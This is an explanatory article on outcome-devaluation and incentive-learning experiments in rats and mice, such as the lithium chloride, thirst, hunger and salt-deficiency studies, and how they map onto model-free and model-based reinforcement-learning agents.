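# Outcome devaluation and incentive learning tests for reinforcement-learning agents

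## What does an outcome devaluation test measure?

Outcome devaluation is a laboratory procedure for finding out why an animal performs a learned action. An experimenter trains the animal to act for a particular outcome, usually a food, then makes that food unattractive and gives the animal another chance to act. If the animal now acts less, it was acting at least partly to get the food, and if it doesn't, the situation had probably come to trigger the action. Psychologists developed the procedure with rats in the 1970s and early 1980s and have since used it with monkeys and people. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from rewards, now describe two families of algorithm partly by how they would behave in this test.

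Outcome devaluation tests bear on an old dispute about what animals learn. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike held that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and that the animal retains nothing about the result itself. On his account, a trained rat presses a lever because the lever is there. Edward Tolman argued that animals learn something closer to a map, which includes what each action leads to. Both theories predict that a hungry rat will press for food, so watching it do so cannot settle the dispute. As Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, the predictions differ once the food loses its appeal. The rat should then press less if Tolman is right, and as much as before if Thorndike is right.

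### The three phases and their controls

An experimenter puts a hungry rat in a small chamber with a lever. In the training phase, pressing the lever earns sucrose pellets, though usually not on every press. The experimenter then withdraws the lever. In the devaluation phase, the rat eats sucrose pellets and soon afterwards receives an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that makes it feel ill. After several such pairings, it refuses the pellets. In the last phase, the experimenter returns the lever and counts the presses, which no longer earn anything. This phase is called an extinction test because "extinction" is the gradual disappearance of a response that is no longer rewarded.

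The rat has never pressed the lever and received a pellet that disgusted it. It learned in one phase that pressing brings sucrose and in another that sucrose is bad, and it has to combine the two to work out that pressing is not worth the effort. On Thorndike's account, the rat learned only a link between the lever and pressing, and the illness should have left that link intact because it came while the lever was out of sight.

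For a related reason, the experimenter withholds pellets during the test. If the lever still delivered them, a rat that pressed purely out of habit would soon taste the food it now dislikes and press less through ordinary trial and error. The experimenter could not tell whether the drop came from knowledge the rat brought to the test or from learning during it. Without pellets, any effect of the devaluation has to come from earlier learning, as Perez and Dickinson (2019) point out in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Pressing declines in every rat when no pellets arrive, so a raw count of presses means little without a comparison to rats whose outcome was not devalued.

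That comparison is only informative if the devaluation worked. Experimenters therefore run a consumption test, offering the food freely and measuring how much the rat eats. If the rat still eats the pellets eagerly, its continued pressing is not evidence of habit, because the pellets have not lost their value. Many experimenters also add a rewarded test after the extinction test, in which pressing again produces the devalued food. Even a rat that pressed from habit should then slow down, if the food really has become unpleasant.

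*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports an experiment that illustrates why the rewarded test is useful. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in a fixed order, a chain pull and then a lever press or the reverse, and in a single session this sequence earned them a sucrose solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that in earlier studies had kept the illness from devaluing the sucrose. In a 30-minute extinction test the next day, the rats with immediate illness performed the closing action less than the others did, but the opening action just as often. When sucrose was available again in a later session, the two groups started at similar rates, and the rats with immediate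 illness quickly cut back on both actions. The illness had therefore devalued the sucrose strongly enough to affect the opening action, but had not yet done so during the extinction test. Balleine and colleagues' explanation is that an animal must consume a devalued outcome again before its new value can affect such an action.

### The experiments of 1981 and 1982

Perez and Dickinson list three early studies, from 1974, 1975 and 1980, in which the procedure failed and rats kept pressing for food that experimenters had devalued. The first success was Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They used sugar pellets and grain pellets, training hungry rats to press a lever for one type and giving them the other whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in the experimental group and to the other food in the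 control group. In the extinction test, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

The control rats had also been ill and had also come to reject a food they received in the same experiment. Illness or a general loss of appetite would have slowed both groups equally, so the difference must come from the relation between pressing and the particular food it had earned. Adams and Dickinson ran the study twice to strengthen this argument. In one experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, which leaves open that an aversion to the earned food had spread to everything associated with the days on which pressing earned food. In the other, the foods alternated strictly within each session, so that both were equally associated with the situation, and the result was the same. Reacquisition tests, in which pressing could earn food again, confirmed that the control group's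 aversion to the free food was about as strong as the experimental group's aversion to the earned food. Without that check, a weaker aversion among the controls could have explained part of the difference.

Balleine and colleagues describe early work that used a simpler comparison, between rats that received pellets and illness together and rats that received them at separate times. This rules out the effects of illness itself, but a rejected food could still make the chamber less inviting, so the version with two foods is stronger evidence that rats learn what pressing the lever produces. Other researchers have since found the devaluation effect in people and monkeys.

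In a 1982 study, Adams found that devaluing the food reduced rats' pressing in extinction after a little lever training, but that a comparable devaluation had no effect after a lot. Drummond and Niv give four daily sessions as an example of short training and fifteen as an example of extensive training. Perez and Dickinson credit Adams's study with the first report that training alone can make pressing independent of the outcome's value. Several laboratories have replicated this effect of overtraining and several have failed to, so it is less dependable than textbook accounts suggest.

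The training schedule also matters, which helps to explain the early failures. All three unsuccessful studies had used interval schedules, on which a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of earning a pellet. In 1983 Dickinson and two colleagues compared the schedules directly. They paired each rat on an interval schedule with a rat on a ratio schedule and set the ratio so that a press had the same chance of earning food for both. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. The result held when they matched the rate at which food arrived instead.

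In 1985 Dickinson proposed an explanation that covers both findings. He argued that it depends on whether the animal experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. On an interval schedule, pressing faster brings hardly any more food, so the correlation is low. On a ratio schedule the correlation is high at first, but a heavily trained rat presses at such a steady rate that it has little variation left to learn from. So the same kind of animal pressing the same lever for the same food can be performing an action or a habit, depending on its training history.

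### Goal-directed actions and habits

In this literature, an "action" is goal-directed, meaning that the animal chooses it because of the outcome it expects and that outcome's current value. Perez and Dickinson describe this as a belief that pressing causes pellets combined with a desire for pellets. Devaluation removes the desire but not the belief, so if pressing falls in the extinction test, both must have been guiding it. A "habit" is a response that a situation triggers regardless of its outcome's current value, and it can be recognized because devaluation does not change the pressing.

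Goal-directed and habitual behaviour are defined here by the test's result, but the two results don't provide the same kind of evidence. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that demonstrating a habit requires demonstrating that the behaviour is not goal-directed. A drop in pressing is evidence that the animal uses knowledge of the outcome, whereas the lack of a drop is only an absence of that evidence, which a confused animal or a small sample could also produce. A habit should also persist through contingency degradation, a further test in which the action stops making the outcome any more likely. Most work on habit relies on devaluation, however.

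The test does not have to return a verdict of all or nothing. Studies with people often report a single difference, the number of responses for the outcome that is still valued minus the number for the devalued one. Perez and Dickinson's model gives a way to think about what that difference contains. They write the strength of an animal's tendency to press as

I × g + h

and pass the total through a function that turns it into a probability of pressing. Here g is the strength of goal-directed control, h is the strength of habit, and I is the incentive value of the outcome, which they set at 1 for a valued outcome and 0 for a completely devalued one. Before devaluation a rat presses with strength g + h, and after it with h alone. The drop therefore reflects g, and the presses that remain reflect h.

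They add the two together because of the 1983 experiment. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats pressed less but did not stop, falling to the level of the interval-trained rats. One would expect this if both groups had acquired the same amount of habit and the ratio-trained rats also had goal-directed control. Other theorists think that the two kinds of control compete, or that an animal switches between them from press to press. The number of presses in a whole session can look much the same in each case. On any of these views, a rat can show a clear devaluation effect and still make many of its remaining presses out of habit.

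In the formula, pressing drops only if I changes, where I is the value the animal itself assigns to the outcome when it decides whether to work. A fully goal-directed rat that had not yet registered the devaluation would keep pressing, so it would look habitual in an extinction test.

Evidence from rats with brain damage gives some reason to think that the two results reflect different processes. Drummond and Niv report that after extensive training, rats normally keep pressing for a devalued food, but rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum press less. After moderate training, rats normally press less for the devalued food, but damage to the prelimbic cortex removes that sensitivity. If the test only distinguished strong learning from weak, it would be hard to explain why damage to one region makes rats more sensitive to devaluation and damage to another makes them less sensitive.

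### Model-free and model-based agents

Reinforcement learning has a computational version of the same contrast. An agent in some state takes an action, moves to another state and receives a reward. Here, reward is a number that represents how much an outcome, such as the pellet, is worth. Most algorithms choose between actions by their values. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action.

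A model-free agent learns action values from trial and error. Each time it acts, it compares the action's stored value with the reward it got plus the value of the state it reached. The difference is the reward prediction error, and the agent adjusts the stored value to partly close the gap. With enough experience the stored values become accurate, and choosing then takes little computation, since the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value. But the agent stores nothing else about the action, such as the fact that pressing a lever produced sucrose. If sucrose becomes worthless while the agent is away from the lever, the value of pressing stays the same until the agent presses again and gets a worse result than it expected.

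A model-based agent learns which states follow from which actions and how much reward each state holds. When it has to choose, it runs through possible sequences of actions in this model and adds up the rewards. If the reward stored for sucrose changes, the value of pressing changes the next time the agent computes it, with no further presses needed. The amount of computation soon becomes prohibitive when the agent has to look many steps ahead.

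In 2005 the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and two colleagues turned the resemblance to Thorndike's and Tolman's animals into a theory. They proposed that goal-directed behaviour comes from model-based computation and habitual behaviour from model-free computation. According to Drummond and Niv, the pattern of conditions under which animals do and do not respond to devaluation led them to this proposal. In the theory, the brain estimates how uncertain each system is and relies on the less uncertain one. Model-free values are unreliable at first because they need a great deal of experience, but they improve with practice. Model-based estimates are usable sooner but pick up errors with every simulated step. The theory therefore explains Adams's overtraining result, since long practice on one lever should make the brain rely more on the model-free system.

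Many authors now use "goal-directed" interchangeably with "model-based", and "habitual" with "model-free", but Watson and colleagues describe objections to doing so. The main one is that a model-free agent still chooses by value. It prefers the action that has earned the most reward, whereas a habit in Thorndike's sense involves no evaluation, and in one rival theory habits form through repetition, whether or not the action is rewarded. It seems best to keep the two pairs of terms separate. "Goal-directed" and "habit" describe how behaviour responds to a change in an outcome's worth, while "model-based" and "model-free" describe what an agent stores and computes. Researchers have to infer this for a rat, but can often read it directly from an artificial agent's program.

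### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists who study reward also distinguish wanting from liking. Wanting is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue associated with it. Researchers measure it by how hard an animal pursues the reward, such as how fast a rat runs towards food or how many times it will press a lever. Liking is the hedonic reaction to a reward as the animal consumes it, whether or not the animal is conscious of that reaction. In rats, researchers assess it from movements of the face and mouth as a taste arrives, such as licking or gaping. Wanting and liking usually occur together, but one can change without the other.

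An extinction test counts lever presses while there is nothing to consume, so it measures wanting. Pursuit alone, by a rat or a program, does not measure liking. The consumption test comes somewhat closer to measuring liking, because the animal has the food in its mouth, but the amount it eats also depends on how much it wants more.

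## Why must rats taste a devalued food again before they stop working for it?

A rat that gets ill after eating a food can develop an aversion to it and still keep working for it. The illness changes how the rat will react the next time it eats the food, but its lever pressing depends on a value it stored earlier. That value doesn't change until the rat eats the food again and finds it unpleasant. Hunger and thirst work in a similar way. A rat that has only eaten a type of pellet while hungry will press for it about as hard once it is full. Psychologists use the term "incentive learning" for learning what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

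### Illness with and without a second taste

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson published the central experiment in 1991. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose and then became ill, either immediately, which gave them an aversion to it, or after a delay, which did not. Before the extinction test, Balleine and Dickinson gave some rats of each kind a sucrose solution to drink and the rest water. The lecture slides *Two Kinds of Motivational State* list the four resulting groups.

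| Illness | Drink before the test | Aversion to sucrose | Lever pressing in the extinction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sucrose | Yes | Fell |
| Immediate | Water | Yes | Did not fall |
| Delayed | Sucrose | No | Did not fall |
| Delayed | Water | No | Did not fall |

Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the animals "must also have an opportunity to contact the reinforcer after aversion conditioning". "Reinforcer" is an older term for the outcome.

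The two groups with immediate illness had the same aversion and differed only in what they drank afterwards. If illness alone lowered the value that guides pressing, both should have pressed less. Free sucrose might have made any rat press less, but it did not have that effect on the rats that had delayed illness, which had no aversion. No illness followed the second drink, so it probably did not strengthen the aversion and, if anything, should have weakened it.

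The finding also suggests why the usual devaluation procedure can work without a separate re-exposure step. When an experimenter pairs a food with illness several times, the rat eats the food again at the second pairing, after the first illness, and can discover then that the food has become unpleasant. The procedure therefore already includes re-exposure, and an experimenter can see that re-exposure matters only by preventing it. Some responses do change without re-exposure, such as the final action of the two-step sequence in Balleine and colleagues' 2005 experiment.

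### Changes in hunger and thirst

Poisoning is a drastic way to lower the worth of a food, whereas hunger and thirst rise and fall every day. Edward Tolman argued in 1949 that an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a bodily state only through direct contact with it in that state. Two older ideas about motivation predict instead that a full rat should press less at once, without any special experience. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes the first, Clark Hull's drive theory of 1943, which multiplies the strength of a habit by a general drive to which hunger, thirst and other needs all contribute. A full rat has less drive, so it should press less. The second idea is that the rat expects a pellet and values it according to how hungry it is now.

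In the late 1980s, Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever for either a sucrose solution or food pellets, and to pull a chain for the other. They then made the rats thirsty and counted lever presses in an extinction test. Rats that had pressed for sucrose, which is more useful to a thirsty rat than pellets are, pressed more than rats that had pressed for pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both outcomes while thirsty. Without that experience, it made no difference which outcome the lever had earned (summarised in Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992, *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*).

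Balleine found the same dependence in 1992 when he changed only the degree of hunger. He let half of the rats eat pellets while they were not hungry, then trained all the rats to press for the pellets while hungry. Before the extinction test, he let some of the rats eat freely and kept the others hungry. Full rats that had not eaten the pellets in the earlier feeding pressed as much as the hungry rats. Full rats with that experience pressed less than every other group. The pattern was the same with a solution of maltodextrin, a starchy carbohydrate. To test the opposite change, he trained rats that were not hungry to press for an unfamiliar food and then made them hungry. Hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had eaten the food while hungry.

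Lopez and colleagues then did the experiment with thirst. They ran it once with sucrose and once with maltodextrin, using 16 rats each time, and combined the results. For six days the rats alternated between being thirsty, after 22.5 hours without water, and having free access to water. Half of them drank the solution on the thirsty days and half on the other days, in a separate cage with no lever. All the rats then learned to press the lever while thirsty. After the last training session, the experimenters gave half the rats free access to water, and the next day they tested every rat for 30 minutes with no solution available. The table gives presses in the test as a percentage of presses in the last training session, also 30 minutes long.

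| Drank the solution before training while | Tested while | Presses in last training session | Presses in extinction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 314 | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 271 | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 293 | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 301 | 53% |

The important comparison is between the top two rows. All of these rats had learned to press under identical conditions and had drunk their fill of water before the test. They differed only in whether they had ever drunk the solution when they were not thirsty, and the rats that had done so pressed much less. Water on its own had no such effect. The rats in the second row had alternated between thirsty and non-thirsty days like the others, so they knew what it was like not to be thirsty, but they had never drunk the solution in that state.

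With eight rats in each group, the individual percentages are rough. The 107% group pressed more than the two groups tested thirsty (53% and 66%), which no theory requires, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The statistical test supporting the main claim compared the 40% group with the other three combined, so it doesn't establish that the 40% group pressed less than the thirsty rats.

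Lopez and colleagues also confirmed that the solution was less attractive to rats that were not thirsty. When pressing earned the solution again, these rats pressed at 71% and 77% of their training level, compared with 96% and 85% for the thirsty rats, and their earlier experience no longer made a reliable difference. The rats that had ignored their lack of thirst in the extinction test took account of it once they could drink the solution.

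### Is the learning about the outcome or the situation?

As with an aversion, rats might press less only because the chamber where the drink arrives has become less attractive to them. Lopez and colleagues ruled this out in a second thirst experiment.

Before training, each rat drank one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty. The experimenters then trained the rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Twelve of the 36 rats never learned to pull the chain. The other 24 performed the two actions at almost the same rate in the last training session, 6.0 and 6.2 responses a minute. The experimenters then let these rats drink as much water as they wanted and offered them both the lever and the chain in an extinction test. The rats worked less at whichever action had earned the solution they had drunk when not thirsty. Both solutions had arrived in the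 same chamber equally often, so the rats must have known which action brought which drink.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, repeated both experiments in the opposite direction. They trained rats that had free access to water and then made some of them thirsty. In the extinction test, with seven rats in each group, only those that had drunk the solution while thirsty pressed more. When the lever delivered the solution again, thirsty rats pressed more with or without that experience. When each rat had two levers that earned different solutions, thirst increased pressing on the lever for the solution the rat had earlier drunk while thirsty, relative to the other lever.

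The effect isn't limited to food and drink. Lopez and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Hendersen and Graham, who taught rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp. In a cold room the lamp ought to become pleasant, yet the rats kept avoiding it. They avoided it less only if they had already felt its heat in the cold, at times when their actions did not control it. Burton and Balleine add cases involving sexual rewards, drug-induced changes, and feeding a rat one food until it has had enough.

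Even the connection between hunger and food seems to be partly learned. According to Burton and Balleine, rat pups deprived of food do not look for it unless they have eaten while hungry before, and the same is true of thirsty pups and water. This makes an adult rat's failure to adjust to a new bodily state less strange.

### Mice that became hungrier

Most of these studies come from Dickinson, Balleine and their collaborators, but a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, found a similar effect in mice. In *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018) trained the mice after only two hours without food. Pressing a left lever gave access to a right lever, and one press on the right lever delivered a sucrose solution. They measured presses on the left lever because hunger has less direct influence on actions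 further from the outcome.

After training, 11 mice went 16 hours without food, while a comparison group stayed on two hours. The comparison group had six mice according to the paper's text and five according to the figure caption, and five fits the reported statistics. Both groups then spent an hour in the chamber with free sucrose, about 30 deliveries in all. The 16-hour group licked more and took more licks per bout, which Baltz and colleagues interpret as a sign that the sucrose had become more palatable. In a five-minute test without sucrose the next day, the 16-hour group pressed above its training rate, while the comparison group stayed close to its own. The difference between the groups was borderline significant.

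All of those mice had tasted the sucrose again, so the experiment could not show that they needed to. Baltz and colleagues tested this by training new mice in the same way, depriving them all of food for 16 hours, and varying what happened before the test. Some mice received sucrose in the training chamber, some sat in the chamber without sucrose, some received sucrose elsewhere, and some had neither sucrose nor time in the chamber. Mice that had tasted the sucrose pressed more in the test, and it made no difference where they had tasted it. Time in the chamber without sucrose did not raise pressing. The caption gives 11 mice in each group except the chamber-only group, which had five. These add up to 38 mice, but the reported statistics imply 33.

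Baltz and colleagues also trained mice after 16 hours without food, then cut this to two hours for seven of them. After drinking sucrose in this less hungry state, the seven pressed less, while eight mice that stayed on 16 hours pressed more than before. Baltz and colleagues conclude that mice must experience the sucrose before a drop in hunger changes their pressing. However, every mouse in this experiment had that experience, so the experiment shows only that mice act on a lowered value. Their evidence that mice need to taste the food comes from the experiment in which hunger increased.

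### What the rat stores

The experiments suggest that the rat separately learns which outcome an action produces, as the lever-and-chain experiments show, and what value that outcome has. The rat changes this value by consuming the outcome in a new state, such as hunger, thirst or illness. The state doesn't change the value directly. Dickinson and Balleine's 1994 article, *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, states this generally. The slides *An Interface Problem* quote its central claim, that bodily states such as hunger "do not determine the value of an instrumental goal directly", where an instrumental goal is the outcome of a learned action. The article also describes a separate route by which cues associated with an outcome can affect lever pressing even if the rat hasn't consumed the outcome in the new state.

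In the thirst experiments, Lopez and colleagues' rats drank the solution before they had ever seen the lever, so they cannot have learned then that pressing was less worthwhile when they were not thirsty. They must have attached a value to the drink itself and used it later, when they knew how to get the drink. That value must also have depended on their bodily state, because rats that had drunk the solution only when not thirsty did not press reliably less for it when thirsty than rats that had drunk it thirsty. When the test involves a change of bodily state, then, rats can do the necessary tasting long beforehand, as long as they are in the same state both times. When a food is devalued by illness, they have to taste it after the illness, because before then it isn't unpleasant.

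This fits easily into Perez and Dickinson's formula, I × g + h, where g stands for goal-directed control and h for habit. The results suggest that I, the incentive value, should be a set of values, one for each state in which the rat has consumed the outcome. Suppose that a rat trained while thirsty has g = 2 and h = 1, and that I = 1 for the solution when it is thirsty. Its tendency to press is 3. If it has also drunk the solution when not thirsty and found it worth 0.25, the tendency falls to 1.5 as soon as it has had enough water. If it has never done so, it has no value for that state, goes on using 1, and presses as before. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

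Lopez and colleagues suggest how consumption might set an outcome's value. In 1971 Michel Cabanac had proposed that bodily state changes how pleasant a thing is. If so, a rat could learn what a drink is currently worth from its reaction when it drinks, and store that value together with the state. They cite evidence that hungry rats show stronger positive mouth and face reactions to nutritious solutions, and that rats short of sodium react more positively to salt water, but they knew of no direct evidence for thirst. In Burton and Balleine's similar, more recent account, the rat links the outcome's sensory features to an emotional response, which it may or may not feel, that arises as it consumes the outcome.

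The mouse study gives some support to the idea that reacting to a food and storing its value are different steps. Baltz and colleagues suppressed activity in the orbital frontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while the mice tasted the sucrose in their new state. Their licking still changed with their hunger, which suggests that the sucrose had become more or less palatable to them, but their later pressing did not reflect the new value.

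One system makes an animal hungry and another decides what is worth working for, and only experience keeps the two in step. *An Interface Problem* presents how they come to agree at all as a puzzle, and quotes Dickinson and Balleine on the advantage of this arrangement. They argue that because an animal learns about its own reactions to outcomes, its goal-directed actions are "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation". A rat that is full can still work for food, for instance, if it has learned that the food is worth having. The drawback is that when an animal enters a state in which it has not yet tried the outcome, its actions don't reflect its new needs until it does.

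### How a habit differs

A habit does not depend on the outcome's current value, so tasting the outcome again does not change it. In the formula, re-exposure changes I, which multiplies g but not h. A rat that pressed entirely from habit, with g = 0 and h = 3, would have a tendency of 3 before and after it drank the solution in its new state. The goal-directed rat in the earlier example would also have a tendency of 3 if it had not yet drunk the solution when not thirsty. Re-exposure followed by another extinction test would distinguish the two rats, because only the goal-directed rat would slow down.

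Overtrained rats have often behaved as this predicts, continuing to press the lever even after they have consumed the devalued outcome again and had the chance to learn its new value. Their insensitivity therefore cannot come from a lack of re-exposure to the outcome, as it did for Balleine and Dickinson's rats that drank only water.

Habits and goal-directed actions may also differ in how they respond to a change in hunger. Burton and Balleine argue that bodily states act directly on habits, somewhat as Hull thought, because a habit depends on general arousal and not on the value of a particular food. On that view, a full rat might perform a habit less vigorously straight away, without tasting anything, whereas a goal-directed rat would go on as before until it had eaten the food while full. A drop in pressing after a meal would then be weak evidence of goal-directed control unless it depended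 on eating the food while full or was specific to the action that had earned that food.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a stored value can also be hard to change. In one series of experiments on hungry rats, eating the pellets while full reduced later pressing after moderate training but not after extended training, which looked like the growth of a habit. But the rats with extended training had also eaten far more pellets while hungry, and a second experiment showed that this mattered more than how much they had practised pressing. When the experimenters gave such rats more pellets to eat while full, their pressing fell. A rat that keeps pressing after a brief re-exposure may therefore have a habit, or it may need to eat more of the food while full before the food's stored value changes.

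## When does behaviour change without re-exposure?

In 1992, the psychologist Robert Rescorla directly challenged Balleine and Dickinson's claim, made within the previous year, that rats must taste a devalued food again before they will work less for it. He reported experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. He then paired one outcome with illness from lithium chloride only once, so the rats did not taste it again after the illness, as they would with repeated pairings. In an extinction test with both the lever and the chain available, the rats worked less at the action that had earned that outcome. He found this in all three experiments and published more evidence in 1994.

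Balleine and colleagues describe two views of what the illness does, and Rescorla's result bears on the choice between them. On the first, sucrose becomes a signal for illness, so a rat that expects sucrose from pressing should also expect illness, and one pairing should be enough to discourage pressing. The second comes from John Garcia's work on taste aversion. The illness creates a link that stays hidden until the rat next tastes the sucrose and feels revulsion, and only that reaction gives the rat a new value to act on. Rescorla's rats behaved as the first view predicts and Balleine and Dickinson's as the second predicts, although the procedures were very similar.

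### The response closest to the food

In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, a rat had to push open a panel to reach the recess where the food arrived, which psychologists call the magazine. In Rescorla's chambers, the magazine was open. Balleine and Dickinson's rats were therefore learning two actions, pressing the lever and then pushing the panel, and the experimenters recorded both. After illness, the rats pushed the panel less whether or not they had tasted the sucrose again, but they pressed the lever less only if they had tasted it again.

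In 1992 Balleine found the same split between lever pressing and panel opening when he changed how hungry the rats were. Full rats kept pressing the lever because they had never eaten the pellets while full, but they seldom opened the panel. Rats trained without hunger and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the panel often. When he and three colleagues removed the panel in 1995, a change in hunger altered lever pressing immediately.

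These results suggest that the need for re-exposure depends on how far an action is from the food. Pushing the panel was the last step before eating, and when the panel was gone, pressing the lever became the last step. The panel could be a special case, since it is close enough to the food to smell of it. Balleine and his colleagues therefore trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order for pellets, with no panel. They then fed the rats their ordinary diet, without any pellets, until they were full. The rats performed the second action less often than before, but the first just as often. Rats that had also eaten pellets while full performed the first action less often too, and the extra experience did not further change how often they performed the second. Smell cannot explain this, because the lever came first for some rats and second for others.

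The 2005 experiments repeated the test with illness. In the first, a single bout of illness reduced the closing action but not the opening one. In the second, Balleine and colleagues tested whether tasting the sucrose again would reduce the opening action too. Sixteen thirsty rats learned the sequence for water over twelve sessions, earned sucrose with it in a single session, and were made ill with lithium chloride straight afterwards. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, eight rats received 30 small deliveries of sucrose in the chamber and the other eight received 30 of water.

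In the extinction test a day later, the rats that had drunk sucrose performed the opening action less than the rats that had drunk water, but the two groups performed the closing action equally often. When sucrose was available again, both groups cut back to a similar degree, so the second taste had not simply strengthened the aversion. The closing action may already have fallen about as far as it could, in which case this experiment could not have detected an effect of re-exposure on it.

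Both laboratories seem to have been right, but about different actions. Rescorla's rats were performing the last learned response before the food, while Balleine and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever one step earlier in the sequence. The 1991 claim that rats need re-exposure to adjust an action holds only for actions some distance from their outcome.

It is less clear why distance should matter. Tasting the sucrose changed the opening action, which should not happen if the rat performs that action only because it leads to the closing one, with no thought of sucrose. The rat might have a vaguer idea of the sucrose when it is further away, but it is hard to see why a taste would make that idea more precise. Balleine proposed a more elaborate version in 2001, in which the rat links the closing action with the drink's most noticeable features, because that action comes so close to the sucrose,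 and the opening action with fainter ones. Illness mostly makes the noticeable features unpleasant. When the rat drinks again, it meets both kinds of feature together, and the fainter ones become unpleasant too. This would account for both experiments.

Alternatively, two different processes could be at work. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does. The sight of the lever could predict sucrose in this way and excite the rat, making it press more. Illness would remove this excitement without the rat having to taste the sucrose again. An action further from the sucrose would get little of this boost and would depend on the stored incentive value, which the rat can change only by tasting.

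Two studies that Balleine and colleagues cite fit this proposal. In 2003, Corbit and Balleine presented a separately trained cue for food while rats performed a sequence of actions, and the cue increased the last action but not the first. In 2001, they and a colleague damaged parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Damage to its shell abolished the effect of food cues on learned actions but left the rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to its core did the reverse. It would be hard to explain with a single process why each effect can disappear without the other.

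### Experience the rat already has

Some apparent exceptions arise because the rat has already had the relevant experience. The clearest example is specific satiety, a popular way to devalue a food. The rat eats as much as it wants of one food shortly before the test, so that it tires of that food more than of another. It then works less for that food without a separate re-exposure. But the rat was eating the food while its appetite for it fell, which is exactly the experience that incentive learning requires, so this method cannot be used to test whether tasting is necessary. Balleine and his colleagues avoided the problem in 1995 by letting their rats fill up on ordinary feed instead.

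Dickinson and Dawson found that rats trained while hungry did not favour sucrose over pellets when thirsty unless they had already consumed both while thirsty. In 1996 Shipley and Colwill tried to reproduce this, but their rats favoured sucrose without that experience. They had used a weaker sucrose solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they weakened theirs. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that very dilute sucrose tastes to a rat much like water. Laboratory rats have all drunk water when thirsty, so they would already know the value of such a drink in that state. This explanation was proposed after the result was known, so it needs a separate test.

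A rat's past experience can also weaken the effect of re-exposure. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) found that re-exposure had less effect on heavily trained rats, and attributed this to the many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry.

A simple formula shows how these cases could fit together. Suppose that the incentive value of an outcome, I, is an average over the rat's past experiences of it:

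I = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here v is how good the outcome was on one past occasion, and w is how much that occasion resembles the present one in taste and bodily state. In an invented example, a rat has eaten 100 pellets while hungry, each with v = 1 and with w = 0.1 when the rat is full. It then eats 30 pellets while full, each with v = 0.25 and w = 1. The pellets' value when the rat is full is now (10 + 7.5) ÷ 40, or 0.44. If the rat had eaten 500 pellets while hungry, the same 30 would lower the value only to (50 + 7.5) ÷ 80, or 0.72, and reaching 0.44 would take 150 pellets eaten while full. With no pellets eaten while full, the value stays at 1, as it does for rats without re-exposure. The formula also fits dilute sucrose, since the rat's many drinks of water while thirsty would resemble it closely enough to count.

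On this reading, none of the three cases is evidence against incentive learning. They show that incentive learning depends on everything the rat has consumed, in every state, including before the experiment began. To show that re-exposure is necessary, an experimenter has to use an outcome unlike anything the rat has consumed in the new state.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

An average of past experiences can never be better than the best of them. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested a case in which every relevant experience had been bad. They chose sodium deficiency because they wanted a bodily state that their rats had never been in. Laboratory diets contain so much salt that rats almost never run short of it (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*).

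Twelve rats had small tubes implanted so that experimenters could squirt liquid directly into their mouths. When a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a squirt of 9% salt solution followed, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sucrose, and a third lever was followed by no liquid. The rats did not have to do anything to receive either liquid. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sucrose lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

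One night the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They approached the sucrose lever as much as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not made them more active or more interested in levers in general. More than 80% of the rats made some of the mouth and paw movements that rats make to pleasant tastes, although they had received no liquid.

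The experimenters then gave the salt squirts again. Positive reactions to the salt itself were 40 times as frequent as on any previous day, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. But tasting the salt did not make the rats approach the lever more than they already had, whereas in the lever-pressing experiments tasting was what changed behaviour.

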